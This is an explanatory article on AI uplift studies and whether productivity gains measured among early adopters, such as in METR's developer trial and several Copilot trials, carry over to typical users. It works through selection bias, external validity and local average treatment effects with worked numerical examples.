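# Do AI productivity and capability gains measured among early adopters carry over to typical users?

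## What AI uplift studies measure and whom they describe

An AI uplift study measures how much an AI system changes the quality or speed of people's work, compared with the same work done without it or with an older model. Governments and AI companies increasingly rely on such studies to decide what to release and under what conditions. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields from biosecurity to education. Of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed, 15 were randomised trials.

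The results of such trials can differ widely, and programming is the best-known case. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which programmers sped up by 21% and 56%, and field studies in which their output rose by 14% to 51%. In the paper's own trial, run at the research non-profit METR, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI.

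Both kinds of number have been reported as the effect of AI. GitHub's *Research* (2024), a company post about the Copilot coding assistant, restates a laboratory result as a general claim that the product helps developers code "up to 55% faster". Fortune presented the slowdown among METR's 16 developers as a challenge to the dominant view that AI makes workplaces efficient. In an August post about how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) writes that it had worried readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools are not useful in general, so it put a lot of context in the title of the main chart.

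These numbers could all be right, because they come from different programmers doing different work with different tools. Most people who quote them want to know about people the studies didn't measure.

### How a randomised trial estimates uplift

The effect of AI on how long a task takes a worker is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the time the task takes with AI and Y(0) is the time it takes without. Researchers can observe only one of these times, because the worker does the task only once. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not does little to solve this problem, since those who chose it may have been faster to begin with.

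A randomised trial gets round this with a coin toss. Heads, and the participant joins the treatment group, which has the AI; tails, and the participant joins the control group, which does not. (Some trials, METR's among them, toss the coin for each task instead of each person.) With enough tosses, chance spreads talent, experience and enthusiasm about evenly over the two groups, and the difference between their averages estimates the average treatment effect:

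ATE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

Here E stands for the mean over some stated group of people. The mean depends on who is in the group, because individual effects can differ a great deal. If AI saves one analyst 40 minutes on a report, saves a second 5 minutes, and adds 15 minutes for a third, the average treatment effect is a saving of 10 minutes, although none of the three saved that amount. If the first analyst were replaced by another like the third, the average would become a loss, even with the same tool and the same report.

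Researchers running programming trials usually report the effect as a percentage. Becker and colleagues divide the average time with AI by the average time without it and subtract one, so −50% means half the time and +100% means twice the time. Halving the time doubles the speed, so "50% faster" in a headline could mean either 50% less time or 50% more speed.

The measured uplift also depends on which older tools the control group can use. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that control groups in safety trials often keep basic internet access, so the trials measure what AI adds to a search engine. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that programmers had autocomplete long before they had Copilot.

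Chance also affects the results. A different draw of participants would have given a somewhat different estimate, so researchers report a confidence interval, a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true average in a fixed share of repeated trials, usually 95%. For the slowdown, METR (2026) gives an interval from 2% to 39% more time, which narrowly excludes zero. Ten of the same developers returned for a second trial with newer tools, which gave an estimate of 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. That interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with anything from a large speed-up to a modest slowdown.

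A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation. It narrows as the trial grows, even if none of the participants resemble the people the question is about.

### Internal and external validity

The standard names for the two ways a trial can fail come from *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 chapter by the psychologist Donald Campbell and the statistician Julian Stanley. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in the particular experiment, and external validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to.

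A trial's result can be true of its participants without applying to other people. *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues, 2018) reports a satirical trial in which 23 of the 92 aircraft passengers approached agreed to jump with either a parachute or an empty backpack, assigned at random. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the parachutes made no difference for those 23 people. According to the medical magazine ENTtoday, they jumped from an average height of 0.6 metres out of stationary aircraft, whereas the passengers who did not enrol were at an average of 9,146 metres and moving at 800 km/h. The trial had internal validity, but its result does not apply to skydivers because it included nobody for whom a parachute would have mattered.

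METR's position on its own slowdown result is a milder version of the same thing. METR expresses confidence in the measurement's internal validity, which is consistent with its progress report (METR, 2025) describing the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one specific setting.

Improving one of the two kinds of validity tends to weaken the other. A short, supervised trial keeps the control group from using AI but bears little resemblance to a job. A trial that runs for months in a real workplace is more realistic, but the control group could use a chatbot at home during that time. As McCaslin and colleagues observe, patients in the control group of a drug trial usually cannot get the drug, whereas anyone can get commercial AI.

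Campbell and Stanley thought the question of external validity "never completely answerable", because no inductive inference is ever quite secure. It can still be partly answered, but someone has to say what the result should extend to. The economist Charles Manski's stricter definition makes this target explicit. As Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) quote it in *External Validity*, an experiment has external validity if outcomes in its treatment group have the same distribution as they would in an actual programme. For AI, the programme might be a bank giving an assistant to all its staff.

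### Who early adopters are

The people who are easiest to study with a new tool are those who already want it. The sociologist Everett Rogers, whose account of how innovations spread is still the usual starting point, sorted adopters by when they take something up: innovators first, then early adopters, the early majority, the late majority and finally the "laggards". More broadly, "early adopter" can mean any person or organisation that takes up a tool well before most of its eventual users, which covers Rogers's first two groups.

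Much of the early evidence came from farming. *Adopters of New Farm Ideas*, a bulletin for agricultural advisers by Bohlen, Coughenour, Rogers and colleagues, reports that hybrid seed corn took about 14 years to reach most farmers. About one farmer in forty was an innovator, and about one in eight belonged to the next group to adopt. The innovators had more schooling than other farmers, larger and more specialised farms, higher incomes, and more direct contact with scientists. Consumer technology shows a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *28% of Americans are ‘strong’ early adopters of technology* (2016) found that a preference for new products was more common among younger men and people with higher incomes.

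A careful trial that randomly assigns hybrid seed to fields, but only on early adopters' farms, would accurately measure the seed's effect on those farms. Randomization can't show whether a smallholder with poorer soil and no adviser would get the same yield. Randomized studies of AI use among early adopters have the same limitation.

Early adopters of AI can differ from later users in at least four respects.

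Skill with AI tools raises the gain from using them, while skill at the job may lower it. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice with generative AI would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning. According to Becker and colleagues, most existing studies find that less experienced workers benefit more. An expert who adopts new tools early could therefore gain either more or less than a colleague who adopts them later.

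Early adopters also differ from typical users in motivation. Enthusiasts spend the hours needed to learn what a tool is good for, and some come to dislike working without it so much that METR had trouble recruiting developers for its second trial. Early adopters probably also have more tasks on which AI does well, since someone who drafts text all day has more reason to try a language model than someone who works on building sites.

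Finally, early adopters are more likely to have employers who pay for licences, arrange training and tolerate a few weeks of disruption. Organisations, like individuals, choose whether to take part in studies. Most of the studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews used convenience sampling, which means recruiting whoever is within reach, through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

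A person can be an early adopter of one innovation and a late adopter of another, according to the University of Wisconsin Extension's summary of Rogers. The summary adds that the innovation itself may change as it spreads from early adopters to the majority. Bohlen and colleagues found that farmers were fairly consistent from one farm practice to the next, but consistency within a trade is little evidence that a lawyer who adopted smartphones early will also adopt AI early.

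### Three target populations

Whether any of this biases an estimate depends on the target population, meaning the people, tasks and settings that a decision or forecast is about. Uplift studies are used to draw conclusions about three such populations, and organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses the word for any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it in connection with bad actors performing harmful tasks.

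Ordinary workplaces are the largest setting to which these findings might be applied. An employer considering buying AI for 500 people needs to know the average effect across all 500, including those who will try it twice and stop. A result from volunteers will often be higher than that average.

Researchers and engineers at AI companies are a much smaller group, but forecasters care about them because AI that speeds up their work could speed up AI development. METR calls tracking this a top priority and considers its developer trials a promising method for early warning. People who build AI tools presumably use them sooner and more heavily than almost anyone else, so a sample of typical office workers would be biased for estimating gains in this group.

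People who try to misuse AI, for instance to make a biological weapon or break into a network, are the hardest to study. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees addressed this risk in some way. Researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, so students, professionals or domain experts stand in for them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will use college students who are highly motivated and familiar with AI systems. The results can inform safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Average results are poorly suited to this purpose, because the danger may come from one unusually capable person or an organised group.

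If a laboratory trial recruits students who are keener and better practised with AI than most employees, its average gain would probably be too high an estimate for a company's whole workforce. It would also be a poor guide to gains among AI researchers, who have years of expertise in a different field. The average might be about right for a lone, educated amateur with bad intentions, and it could be far too low for a well-funded team with a year to spare.

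The enthusiasts who stayed out of METR's second trial are a similar case. METR concludes that it is probably missing data on the most active adopters, "who may be of most interest". Their absence matters most to someone who wants to know about AI companies, and much less to an employer with few such people on staff. A complaint that a sample is unrepresentative is therefore incomplete without a stated target population.

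### What has to carry over

To hold outside its trial, a result has to generalize across four factors: people, tasks, settings and versions of the tool. These factors closely resemble the persons, settings, treatments and outcomes across which methodologists usually ask whether an effect holds. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as information about one combination of the four factors, not about AI in general.

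A study's participants may resemble typical users even if its tasks don't resemble those users' work. A programmer may finish a self-contained exercise much faster with AI but gain nothing when fixing a bug in a million lines of old code. In safety research, this mismatch can hide a danger because researchers have to pick one route to a harmful outcome to study. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that a trial that finds no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

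Settings include the time available, the standard the work must meet, who checks it, and what the participant could gain or lose. According to McCaslin and colleagues, proper incentives may dramatically affect how participants perform. A student on a flat fee may give up on a failed experiment that a determined attacker would repeat ten times.

AI tools can change while a trial is running, a problem that older fields seldom face. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model began to refuse far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Even if the model stays the same during the trial, the published result soon describes a product that few people still use. Becker and colleagues tested the tools available from February to June 2025 and said that later models might speed up developers in the same setting. By February 2026, METR thought it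 likely that developers were gaining more from AI than a year earlier, though it called its new data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

Users change along with the tools. Another interviewee complained that researchers often fail to distinguish how well people do with AI today from how well they would do a few years after a model's launch, once they had become much better at using it. A trial measures current performance, while decisions about releasing a model usually depend on how people will perform later. By then, today's late adopters may have the habits that only enthusiasts have now.

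## How the choice of participants changes the measured average

In a hypothetical firm, 1,000 workers all produce the same amount without AI. With AI, 200 enthusiasts produce 40% more, a middle group of 500 produces 10% more, and a reluctant group of 300 produces 5% less, perhaps because they spend more time correcting the tool's mistakes than it saves them. The average treatment effect across the firm is 0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 11.5%.

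The firm knows none of this, so it runs a randomised pilot and asks for volunteers. All 200 enthusiasts sign up, along with 100 people from the middle group. Apart from chance error, the pilot gives an average gain of 30%. Now suppose the firm had instead warned that half the participants would have to work without AI for three months. The enthusiasts refuse, everyone else agrees, and the trial gives an average gain of about 4.4%. (METR's second developer trial lost some of its keenest users in a similar way.)

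| Group | Workers | Gain with AI | Number in the pilot | Number in the trial that enthusiasts refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 200 | +40% | 200 | 0 |
| Middle group | 500 | +10% | 100 | 500 |
| Reluctant group | 300 | −5% | 0 | 300 |
| Average gain | | 11.5% | 30% | 4.4% |

Both trials are internally valid, but one gives an estimate for the whole firm that is more than twice the true figure, and the other gives one that is less than half of it.

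### The bias as a covariance

Write τ for a worker's gain from AI, and let S equal 1 for a worker who takes part in the study and 0 for one who does not. The gap between the study's average and the population's average is then

E[τ | S = 1] − E[τ] = Cov(S, τ) / P(S = 1)

The identity follows from the definition of covariance, Cov(S, τ) = E[Sτ] − E[S]E[τ]. S is 1 for participants and 0 for everyone else, so E[S] = P(S = 1) and E[Sτ] = P(S = 1) × E[τ | S = 1]. The covariance is therefore P(S = 1) times the gap, and dividing by P(S = 1) gives the identity. Andrews and Oster (2019) use a version of it, which they credit to Olsen and colleagues, in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*.

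In the pilot, 30% of the workers take part and gain 30% on average, so E[Sτ] is 0.3 × 30 = 9. Subtracting 0.3 × 11.5 leaves a covariance of 5.55, and dividing by 0.3 gives a bias of 18.5 percentage points. In the trial without enthusiasts, the covariance is 3.5 − 0.8 × 11.5 = −5.7, and dividing by 0.8 gives a bias of −7.1 points.

P(S = 1) is always positive, so the sign of the covariance gives the direction of the bias. This is useful because researchers rarely know the gains of the people who stayed out, but they may have good reason to think that whatever drew others in also raised or lowered their gains.

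The size of the bias is easier to see if the covariance is split into a correlation and two standard deviations. With p for the share of the population that takes part, ρ for the correlation between taking part and gaining, and σ for the standard deviation of gains, the identity becomes

bias = ρ × σ × √((1 − p) / p)

These factors match the conditions for bias that *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) lists: people differ in their chance of enrolling and in their gains, and the two are correlated. Any group of volunteers would have the same average gain if everyone gained 11.5%. If the firm picked participants at random and all of them agreed, enrollment and gains would be correlated only by chance.

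For a given correlation, the bias is larger when a smaller share of the population takes part. The square root in the formula is 0.5 when 80% take part and about 4.4 when 5% do. Gains in the example firm have a standard deviation of 15.7 points, so at 5% participation a correlation of just 0.1 would add nearly 7 points to an average of 11.5%. The formula does not include the number of participants, so a larger pilot with the same participation rate and the same kinds of volunteers has the same bias.

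Economists call a positive covariance selection on gains, meaning that people who benefit more are more likely to adopt the tool or enter the study. Such selection is often sensible. If the 300 workers whom AI slows down never open it and everyone else uses it, the firm's output rises by 13%, compared with 11.5% if everyone uses it. The effect of making a tool available is therefore a different quantity from the effect of everyone using it, and an employer who doesn't intend to force anyone to use the tool mostly needs to know the effect of making it available.

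### What a randomised offer identifies

A firm can measure the effect of making a tool available by offering licences to a random selection of all its staff, who can use or ignore them. It then compares everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not, regardless of who used the tool, because comparing users with non-users would undo the randomisation.

Suppose 40% of the winners take up the tool, nobody else has access to it, and average output is 8% higher among all the winners than among the losers. The winners who ignored the offer contributed nothing to the rise, so the users account for all of it, and their average gain is 8 / 0.4 = 20%.

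Imbens and Angrist (1994) named this quantity in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* and proved when the calculation is valid. It is the average effect among people whose use of the treatment depends on the offer, usually called compliers. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives the formula as the effect of the offer divided by the compliers' share of the population.

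The calculation assumes that the offer affects output only through use of the tool. Assigning offers by lottery doesn't guarantee this, as Imbens and Angrist point out. If each licence came with a day's training in planning one's work, some winners would improve without opening the tool, and the calculation would attribute the benefit of the training to AI.

The offer must also change people's use of AI in only one direction, a condition that Imbens and Angrist call monotonicity. If it leads some people to start using AI and others to stop, the gains of the first group can cancel out the losses of the second, and the comparison may show no effect even when AI helps everyone who uses it. In Imbens and Angrist's example, one of two officials screens each applicant to a social programme. The more lenient official accepts more people overall but may still reject some whom the stricter one would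 have accepted, so the method fails. A free software licence is more likely to meet the condition, since few people would stop using AI because their employer offered them one.

Some workers who aren't offered a licence will use a chatbot anyway. If 10% of them do, the offer raises use by only 30 percentage points, and the estimate becomes 8 / 0.3, or about 27%. This estimate excludes the keenest workers, who would have used AI even without a licence, and those who ignored the offer.

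The trial doesn't measure how AI would affect the 60% who declined in the original case. The average effect across the firm would be 14% if they would gain 10%, but only 5% if they would lose 5%. The trial's results would be the same either way, so a manager who makes the tool compulsory because "users gained 20%" is guessing how it will affect most of the staff. In the firm of 1,000, an offer that only the enthusiasts accepted would also raise the average by 8%, because 20% of the staff would gain 40%, so the 8% figure alone doesn't show which group accepted.

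### Reweighting and its main assumption

If researchers know how gains differ between groups, and how large each group is in the target population, they can correct for an unrepresentative sample by reweighting:

average in the target population = Σ (share of group g in the target population × average effect in group g)

Suppose the pilot had recruited 200 enthusiasts, 80 people from the middle group and 20 from the reluctant one. Its raw average would be 29%. Weighting the three groups' effects by their true shares of 20%, 50% and 30% recovers the population average of 11.5%. This correction makes the estimate less precise, because the reluctant group gets 30% of the weight but its effect is measured from only 20 people.

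Reweighting works only if people in the study gain as much, on average, as people outside it who belong to the same group. Researchers therefore have to measure every trait that both affects the gain and differs between the study and the target population. Degtiar and Rose add that every group must appear in the study. The original pilot had nobody from the reluctant group, and reweighting its other two groups gives 18.6%, which is still far too high. The tool must also be the same in the study and the target population. Finally, one person's result must not depend on how many others take part, which is doubtful where colleagues teach each other to use AI.

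Measuring every relevant trait is the hardest requirement to meet, because personnel files record job titles but not enthusiasm. Say the firm has 500 analysts and 500 clerks. The analysts include 150 enthusiasts, 250 of the middle group and 100 of the reluctant, and would gain 16% on average. The clerks include 50 enthusiasts, 250 of the middle group and 200 of the reluctant, and would gain 7% on average. All 200 enthusiasts volunteer for the pilot, along with 50 analysts and 50 clerks from the middle group. Among the volunteers, analysts gain 32.5% on average and clerks gain 25%.

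Reweighting the pilot to equal numbers of analysts and clerks gives an average gain of 28.75%, which removes only 1.25 of the 18.5 points of bias. The rest remains because, within each job, the people who volunteered are the ones who gain most. The pilot's data would not reveal this problem, since both jobs are represented and the arithmetic is right.

Andrews and Oster suggest a way to judge how much selection into a study might bias its result. Researchers estimate the bias due to the traits they can see, then ask how many times larger the total bias would have to be to overturn their conclusion. The method is an approximation that assumes selection is fairly weak. Andrews and Oster apply it to an experiment at a Chinese call centre, where about half the workers volunteered to work from home and the firm randomised among the eligible volunteers. The volunteers had longer commutes and more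 often had children. Correcting for these and other recorded traits moved the estimated effect of working from home on job performance only from 0.271 to 0.289. For the average effect across all eligible workers to be zero, the total bias would have to be 14.7 times the bias from recorded traits and run in the opposite direction.

Andrews and Oster consider that implausible, because commuting time and children are probably among the main reasons people volunteer to work from home. But their argument depends on what the records include. In the firm of analysts and clerks, the total bias is 14.8 times the part that job titles reveal. An AI pilot that records age, job and tenure, but not how much people already use AI, probably resembles this firm more than the call centre.

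### The Opower energy trials

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, tested such corrections on an unusually large set of real trials. Opower worked with electricity suppliers to post households reports that compared their electricity use with that of 100 neighbours in similar-sized homes and suggested ways to save. By February 2013, the programme had run in 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Only about 0.6% of the households that received reports opted out in the first year, so there was very little selection by households. The selection came from suppliers, which decided whether to join and which customers to include.

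Allcott used household-level data from the first ten sites, covering about 508,000 homes, to predict electricity savings at the next 101. Households at the first ten sites cut their electricity use by about 1.7%, but the average at the later sites was 1.26%. The savings differed even though conditions for extrapolation looked favourable, with ten replications around the country and good data on incomes, houses and heating.

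Reweighting the early households to resemble the later ones in their traits still over-predicted the later savings by 0.41 percentage points, about a third of the true effect. A linear adjustment for those traits was off by 0.66 points in the same direction. More homes at the later sites had electric heating, which went with larger savings at the early sites, so the adjustment raised the prediction even though actual savings at the later sites were lower. In a nationwide programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

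The early sites differed in ways that household data did not capture. Suppliers in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to join, and their customers responded more strongly to the reports. Investor-owned suppliers tended to wait until others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers responded less. Many suppliers also began with heavy electricity users, who had more to save, and added other customers later. Even with data on the suppliers themselves, Allcott could explain just under a third of the decline in the effect from earlier to later sites.

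Little of the selection between suppliers was deliberate. Opower's founders approached between 50 and 100 companies, starting with personal contacts, and worked with those that agreed. Neither Opower nor the suppliers knew where the reports would work best. The experiment that inspired the programme fits the same pattern. Researchers hung similar comparisons on the doors of about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those at Opower's first ten sites.

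Allcott uses the term "site selection bias" for cases where a programme's effect in the organisations that adopt or evaluate it differs from its effect in other organisations. The covariance identity still applies, with S now marking sites instead of people. The bias can be negative if, for example, innovative organisations already run so many good programmes that one more adds little.

Allcott cites a medical example from work by Wennberg and colleagues. Two large trials in the 1990s tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. The trials had good results, and use of the operation nearly doubled. But death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and some of their patients might have done better on drugs.

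Repeating a trial does not remove selection bias if only willing sites take part. In *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings*, Ahlin (2023) identifies two errors in a simple comparison of organisations that adopt a programme with those that do not. The adopters might have had different results even without the programme, and they might also gain more from it. Randomising within a willing organisation removes only the first error. Ahlin shows that, because the two errors can partly cancel out, a randomised trial may in theory be further from the population average than the simple comparison.

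The Opower data give that possibility little support. Allcott found that randomised results from other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself. But Ahlin's argument concerns risky programmes, which managers join only if they expect to benefit, and a letter about electricity use carries little risk. A firm deciding whether to let AI answer its customers has more to lose, so its own forecast of the gain probably matters more.

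### Nudges that shrank at scale

Effects can also shrink for reasons unrelated to who took part. Nudges are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter or a reminder. According to *Scaling Nudges* (2025), early successes led hundreds of organisations worldwide to adopt such methods, but later trials gave inconsistent results and smaller effects at scale than expected.

In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with every trial run by two of the largest government nudge units in the United States, a total of 126 trials covering 23 million people. The published nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, while the government units' nudges raised it by 1.4 points.

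DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small trials. A small trial produces a statistically significant result only if its estimate is large, so if journals prefer significant results, the published average will be too high. Differences between the nudges themselves, such as topic and method, explain most of the rest, which leaves little to attribute to unusually responsive participants.

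The same algebra describes selective publication, with S marking which trials are published and τ standing for each trial's estimate. Publishing every trial would remove this bias, whereas recruiting more typical participants would not affect it. When a large AI rollout disappoints after promising pilots, part of the reason may be that the pilots' participants were atypical or that less successful pilots went unpublished.

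DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the government units' results. In a 2020 version of their paper, they report that most forecasters guessed too high, while people who ran nudges professionally were almost exactly right.

### When the people least likely to join gain most

The people who would gain most can also be less likely to take part. In *Who Benefits from Universal Child Care?*, Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2018) studied a German reform of the 1990s that entitled every child to a heavily subsidised half-day child care place from the age of three. Towns created places at different speeds, so whether a child could start early depended partly on where and when the child was born. The researchers treated this variation much like a randomised offer, to separate the effect of child care from the effect of differences between the families that choose it and those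 that don't.

Their data cover 135,906 children in one region of Lower Saxony, 51% of whom attended for at least three years. Before starting school, every child had a compulsory examination by a government paediatrician, who judged whether the child was ready.

For children who attended early, the estimated effect on the chance of being judged ready was −5.1 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For children who did not, early attendance would have raised that chance by a statistically significant 17.3 points. The average effect over all children was 5.9 points, also not distinguishable from zero. Attending early was therefore negatively correlated with benefiting from it, and the point estimate for attenders was 11 points below the average for all children. Researchers who studied only families already using early child care could have concluded that it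 had no effect, and missed the children who stood to benefit.

The care children would otherwise have received explains much of this. Child care was of similar quality everywhere, but home environments varied widely, so children from disadvantaged families had more to gain from attending. Children of immigrants were about 20 percentage points less likely to attend early, and early attendance closed the gap in school readiness between them and other children.

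Parents and childcare centres also made the enrolment decisions, rather than the children who stood to gain. Parents weighed their own careers as well as the child's development, and over-subscribed centres considered mothers' employment and time on the waiting list. By contrast, most studies of secondary school and university find that people who would gain more are much more likely to enrol. A Norwegian vocational rehabilitation programme showed signs of the reverse pattern, and Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that caseworkers picked the most employable applicants rather than those training would help most.

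A manager handing out a limited number of AI licences could easily do the same. If the licences go to the strongest performers, and weaker performers would have gained more, the pilot will understate how much the tool could help the whole staff. If the firm asks for volunteers, they are more likely to have already found a use for the tool, so the pilot will probably overstate how much it could help. A report of an AI pilot should therefore state who chose the participants and why, as well as how many there were.

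## Software developer trials and who took part in them

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports what its researchers believed was the first controlled experiment on AI in professional programming. The participants were self-selected. In May 2022, the researchers posted a job on the freelancing site Upwork for JavaScript programmers to try a productivity tool, which the post named as Copilot. They sent 166 offers, and 95 freelancers accepted. The researchers randomly chose 45 of them to get Copilot and left the other 50 to work as usual. All 95 were asked to build the same toy web server, which had to pass 12 automatic tests, and the pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on how fast they finished.

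Developers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a 55.8% reduction (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished, so they leave out about a quarter of the participants who were randomly assigned. Most of those who finished were aged 25 to 34 and lived in India or Pakistan, and their median income was between $10,000 and $19,000 a year.

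Peng and colleagues suggest that if the result held for the 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical occupations, it would have a notable effect on GDP growth. But their freelancers had little in common with that workforce, and the exercise was even less like the work those people do. Becker and colleagues point out that a basic web server probably resembles much of the code the model was trained on.

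*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial in which Google gave its own engineers a harder task. A team separate from the researchers emailed engineers across the company, and 96 took part. All had worked there for at least a year and knew the programming language C++. They had to add a logging service to ten files of existing code. Half could use three in-house AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from plain-English requests.

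The AI group averaged 96 minutes and the control group 114, a statistically significant difference. After adjusting for seniority, hours of coding per day and use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated a time saving of 21%. People usually quote this figure from the trial, but it is not statistically significant, because its interval runs from about 40% less time to 3% more. The participants were established employees of one very large technology company, working on unfamiliar code with tools they knew well.

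### When the employer chooses the sample

Both of those trials relied on people who agreed to take part. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses three experiments in which companies chose the developers, 4,867 in total. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave a random group of their developers access to Copilot in 2022 and 2023 to help decide how widely to adopt it. The main outcome is the number of pull requests (batches of code changes submitted for review) each developer completes per week.

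Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails five months later raised the figure to 42.5%. Accenture added a training session and asked managers to encourage their teams, and take-up levelled off at just over 60%. In all three companies, 30–40% of developers never tried Copilot, although it ran inside the editor they already used.

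Among developers who used Copilot because they were offered it, completed pull requests rose by 26% (the local average treatment effect). The standard error is 10.3 points, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. The point estimate in that experiment was a 39% drop in pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including it would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

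The effect of being offered Copilot was far smaller. Across Microsoft and Accenture, Cui and colleagues estimate that the offer raised pull requests by 4.7%, which is not distinguishable from zero. This estimate covers the first months of each experiment, when fewer than half of the invited Microsoft developers had signed up, so the effect would probably grow as more people used the tool. Still, a manager who bought licences for everyone expecting a 26% gain could have seen about a fifth of that in the first six months.

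At Microsoft, 82% of developers with below-median tenure had tried Copilot by the end of the study, compared with 72% of longer-tenured developers. The newer employees also appeared to gain more, with pull requests rising by an estimated 39%, compared with 13% for the longer-tenured group. By job level, the estimated increases were 40% for juniors and 7% for seniors. Neither difference in gains is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and p = 0.13), although the paper's abstract reports greater gains for less experienced developers without this qualification.

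If the pattern is real, developers who stood to gain more were more likely to adopt the tool (selection on gains), and 26% is too high an estimate for those who didn't adopt it. But Cui and colleagues think the direction of selection may differ between firms. At Accenture, where managers were pushing the tool, some people may have adopted it to please them rather than because they expected it to help. It is also unclear from the other two trials who gains most. Peng and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced freelancers. At Google, senior engineers seemed to gain slightly more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

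Comparing the three trials requires converting time savings to gains in output. Taking 55.8% less time means producing 126% more per hour, and taking 21% less means producing 27% more. The estimated gains are then 126% for freelancers on a set exercise, about 26% for Google's engineers and for Copilot users in the three companies, and about 5% for everyone at those companies who was offered Copilot. Part of this decline is unrelated to who took part. Cui and colleagues note that coding is only one part of a developer's job, so time saved on it need not turn into more code.

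These trials tested tools that suggest the next few lines of code. Programmers have since moved to agents that carry out whole tasks, so the trials are now mostly of historical interest. Companies with a stake in the tools ran or supplied all of the trials. GitHub and Microsoft staff worked on two, and Google tested its own product. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, counts METR's 2025 trial as the first independent randomised trial among the studies it covers.

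### METR's early-2025 trial

METR sought experienced open-source developers, a very different group from Upwork's freelancers. It recruited 16 through its own contacts and by writing to active contributors to large, popular projects, and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

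Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Becker and colleagues then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported their hours. They completed 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed.

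Because the developers defined the tasks before the draw, AI could not raise the score by splitting one piece of work into several, as it could in a count of pull requests. The analysis fits the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of its time without AI, and AI is 1 if the draw allowed AI and 0 if it did not. The effect of AI is exp(β) − 1. The forecast is in the equation because some tasks are simply bigger than others. That mattered here: the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder, and a plain comparison of average times gives 34% more time with AI. With the forecast included, the result is the 19% slowdown.

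Becker and colleagues still found a slowdown under most of their checks. It was 25% when they measured time by the length of screen recordings and 24% when they used reported hours for the same tasks. It also remained under extreme assumptions about tasks still awaiting review. The result is less certain because few developers took part. The confidence interval's lower end was already close to zero, and the interval widened somewhat when the researchers allowed for variation in which developers were sampled, as well as which tasks.

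Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code extremely well, and the projects were large and complex. The tools were also unreliable, and they lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors have. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. When AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it.

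The trial is therefore a good guide to maintainers of big, old codebases in early 2025, but they are a small minority of programmers. The slowdown was larger on tasks that developers already knew well, and one developer thought AI had saved three hours on a task involving a tool they had never used before. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

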